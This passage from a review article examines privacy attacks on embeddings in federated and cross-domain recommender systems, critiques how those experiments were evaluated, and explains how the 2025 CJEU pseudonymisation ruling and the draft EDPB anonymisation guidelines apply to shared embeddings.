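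The ranking is plausible, because an average over many customers should reveal less about each customer than that customer's own embedding. But the errors are weak evidence for it, because each system learns its own embeddings, which can differ in scale. If one system's numbers are twice as large, the same proportional error gives a mean squared error four times as large. The researchers also don't report the error from always guessing the average embedding, so readers can't tell whether the attacks did any better than that.

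A larger error in the embedding can even go with a more accurate list of purchases. In the earlier example with four items, a customer who had used items 1 and 3 had the embedding (0.5, 0.25). Suppose two attackers estimate it:

| Estimate | Mean squared error | Shortest history that fits | Correct items |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.156 | Items 1 and 3, after correcting the length | 2 of 2 |
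| (0.5, 0) | 0.031 | Items 3 and 4 | 1 of 2 |

The first estimate is twice as long as the true embedding. No possible history gives an embedding that long, so the attacker can tell that the length is wrong and use only the direction. The second estimate has a fifth of the first one's error but leads the attacker to the wrong history.

*MDiffFR* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests protection for a different kind of private information. Its federated recommender handles videos that nobody has watched yet. The server uses BERT, a language model, to turn each video's text into a list of numbers. These numbers guide a diffusion model as it gradually refines random noise into an item embedding, which the server then sends to the phones.

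One attack assumes that 20% of the original text vectors have leaked and that the attacker has the embeddings of all the new videos. The attacker trains a neural network to turn embeddings back into text vectors. Against MDiffFR, the reconstructed vectors had almost no correlation with the real ones on any of four datasets. The attack worked better against an older system that calculates each embedding directly from the text.

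This comparison shows that the attack can work in at least one case, but the near-zero result is suspicious. On one dataset, removing the text guidance cut the share of users' chosen videos that appeared in the top 20 from 10.0% to 2.1%. The embeddings must therefore contain useful information about the text, and an attack that recovers almost none of it is probably too weak. BERT vectors also tend to point in broadly similar directions. Unless the researchers removed that common direction first, always guessing the average of the leaked vectors could probably have done better than the attack.

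Fu and colleagues also argue mathematically that the randomness in the diffusion model limits what an embedding can reveal. The reduction in their formula is:

(p/2) ln(2πeσ²)

Here p is the number of values in the embedding, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of the noise. The paper assumes this quantity is positive, which is true only if σ is above about 0.24, but it doesn't give σ's value. With less noise, the formula no longer shows that the diffusion model leaks less than the older system.

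Neither the attack nor the proof concerns what users watched. A video's description is often public, so recovering it may reveal nothing private. Fu and colleagues note that item embeddings can also encode patterns of user behaviour, but their attack doesn't try to extract them.

### One shop posing as several companies

Many cross-domain experiments treat Amazon's books and films, or its phones and sports goods, as if they belonged to separate companies. Samra and colleagues, who designed a recommender called FLADRec, criticise this practice. Amazon's customers use one account and one website, and the company's recommender can draw on everything they do there. Purchases across its categories may therefore be more closely related than purchases at two unconnected shops.

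They make several other criticisms of the usual experiments:

- Researchers often keep only customers who use both domains. In practice, the overlap is limited.
- The datasets are small, often with fewer than 300,000 interactions, and many of the methods would be too slow for a real service.
- The recommender usually has to rank the right item against a random sample of others, not the whole catalogue.
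- Some experiments let the recommender train on events that happened after the ones it has to predict.

The sampling problem affects privacy tests too. Suppose an attack scores a real purchase higher than 99% of the items in the catalogue. Ranked against 99 random items, the purchase will usually come first or second, which makes the attack look nearly perfect. In a full catalogue of 10,000, about 100 items will rank above it. An attacker without a shortlist has to find the purchase in the full catalogue.

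Samra and colleagues used the Amazon data to compare their results with earlier work, then tested on two pairs of services that really are separate. One pair was the music service Zvuk and the online shop MegaMarket. The other came from TenRec, a dataset covering articles and videos. The recommender had to rank the whole catalogue for both pairs.

| Data | Users whose next item was in FLADRec's top ten | Gain over an ordinary recommender |
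|---|---|---|
| Six Amazon categories, 1,000 candidates | 21% to 36% | 17% to 56% |
| Articles and videos, whole catalogue | 5.3% | 26% |
| Music and shopping, whole catalogue | 10.6% | 19% |

The gains persist in the harder tests, which is encouraging for companies that want to work together. But these tests are also partly artificial. Samra and colleagues removed some users who had only one account so that exactly half of the remaining users had both accounts.

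It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the partner's embeddings. In one test on the articles and videos, FLADRec improved a ranking score by 26.3% for users with both accounts. The gain was still 25.7% when the researchers replaced each user's transferred embedding with a random one at prediction time, and 24.4% with no transferred embedding. Users with only one account gained 25.8%, although the partner had no data about them.

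Samra and colleagues credit most of the improvement to joint training, in which the receiving company sends gradients back to improve the sender's model. They think this also helps users with one account by making the receiving model more robust. But the improvement may also come from longer training, because FLADRec starts from a finished ordinary recommender and trains it further. Giving the ordinary recommender the same extra training without a partner would help separate the two explanations.

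This matters for privacy because a company might keep most of the benefit even if it stopped sending embeddings after training. The partner would then never receive embeddings of customers who joined later. Customers whose embeddings it received during training would still be exposed.

### What companies do in practice

FLADRec is meant for subsidiaries of one group that store their data separately, under what Samra and colleagues call "mild privacy restrictions". It therefore has no dedicated protection against attacks that reconstruct user histories. They suggest adding differential privacy where companies need stronger guarantees, but they don't test how much that would reduce FLADRec's gains.

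The advertising data in FedAds also came from two parties in one group, Alibaba. These examples suggest that sharing within a group is a more realistic setting than sharing between rival shops. It isn't necessarily safer for customers, because sister companies may be able to get each other's item tables more easily, and customers may not know that the companies are related.

Beková and Alves mention outside service providers. A provider that stores embeddings or runs searches on them may hold both the user table and the item table, which is the best position for an attacker. The cross-domain experiments rarely consider this case.

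The attacks described so far were research experiments, mostly on public datasets. Even if there were few reports of real attacks, that would be poor evidence of safety, because nobody else can see what an honest-but-curious partner does with the embeddings it receives.

### When an embedding is personal data

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether data still count as personal after names are replaced with codes (pseudonymisation) depends partly on who holds them, as the EU's highest court confirmed on 4 September 2025.

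The case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about the sharing. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

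The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that opinions relate to the person who expressed them, without any need to examine their content, purpose or effects. It also held that pseudonymised data aren't always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people concerned. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the original holder can identify them. The Single Resolution Board could identify the commenters, so it had to inform them whether or not Deloitte could. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

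The SRB comes under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR. The ruling therefore applies to ordinary companies too, according to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025).

When a film site matches embeddings to its own customers, the embeddings are almost certainly personal data, even if the site can't recover a single book from them. The site knows whose embedding each one is and uses it to choose what that person sees. The bookshop has to tell its customers about the transfer. This doesn't make sharing illegal, but both companies need a legal basis for it and have to keep the data secure.

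The ruling matters more when the recipient gets embeddings labelled with random codes and has no customer list to match them to. A court would then ask whether anyone has means of identification that they are reasonably likely to use. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU* quotes a passage saying that this depends on objective factors, including the "costs of and the amount of time required for identification" and the available technology. Privacy Company's *Has pseudonymised personal data lost its data protection?* explains that an earlier case, Breyer, excludes methods that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate effort.

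The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace a 2014 opinion. Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal for one company and anonymous for another.

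The EU may also amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current definition remained in force in late October.

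### How attack results affect the legal test

Attack experiments give direct evidence of how much an attack costs and how long it takes. RAIFLE took about 20 seconds to attack one user in a test on images, and a company could hardly call that disproportionate effort. The company would have a better argument if an attack took a year of computing per person, at least until someone found a faster method.

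To identify a person from coded embeddings, the recipient first has to work out some of the purchases and then match them to someone, for example through public reviews. Three bestsellers would fit thousands of people, but three obscure books might be enough to find the one reviewer who has written about all of them. Results for rare items are therefore much more useful to a regulator than an average F1, which an attacker can raise by guessing popular books.

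Two criteria in the EDPB's draft guidelines, as summarised in William Fry's *The EDPB's anonymisation standard*, correspond closely to these experiments. "No linkage" means that nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset. "No inference" means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion. Data that fails one of these criteria may still count as anonymous, but the company must then analyse whether the failure makes it possible to identify someone in practice.

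The true positive rate at a low false positive rate shows how often an attacker can confidently conclude, for example, that the person behind a code bought a book about a rare illness. Such a conclusion is much more specific than an uncertain guess at someone's gender, which may not identify anyone.

Item tables and trained models have no row for any particular customer, so whether they legally count as anonymous depends even more on whether attacks can recover personal data from them. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To qualify, the chance of extracting someone's data from the model or obtaining it through queries must be insignificant, given the means people are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB counts resistance to membership inference and reconstruction attacks as relevant evidence.

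By that standard, a bookshop can't rely on a low average score for its item table. If the vector for a book with only one buyer reveals what else that person bought, and a partner could work out who the buyer is, the table contains personal data about that buyer, however well it protects everyone else.
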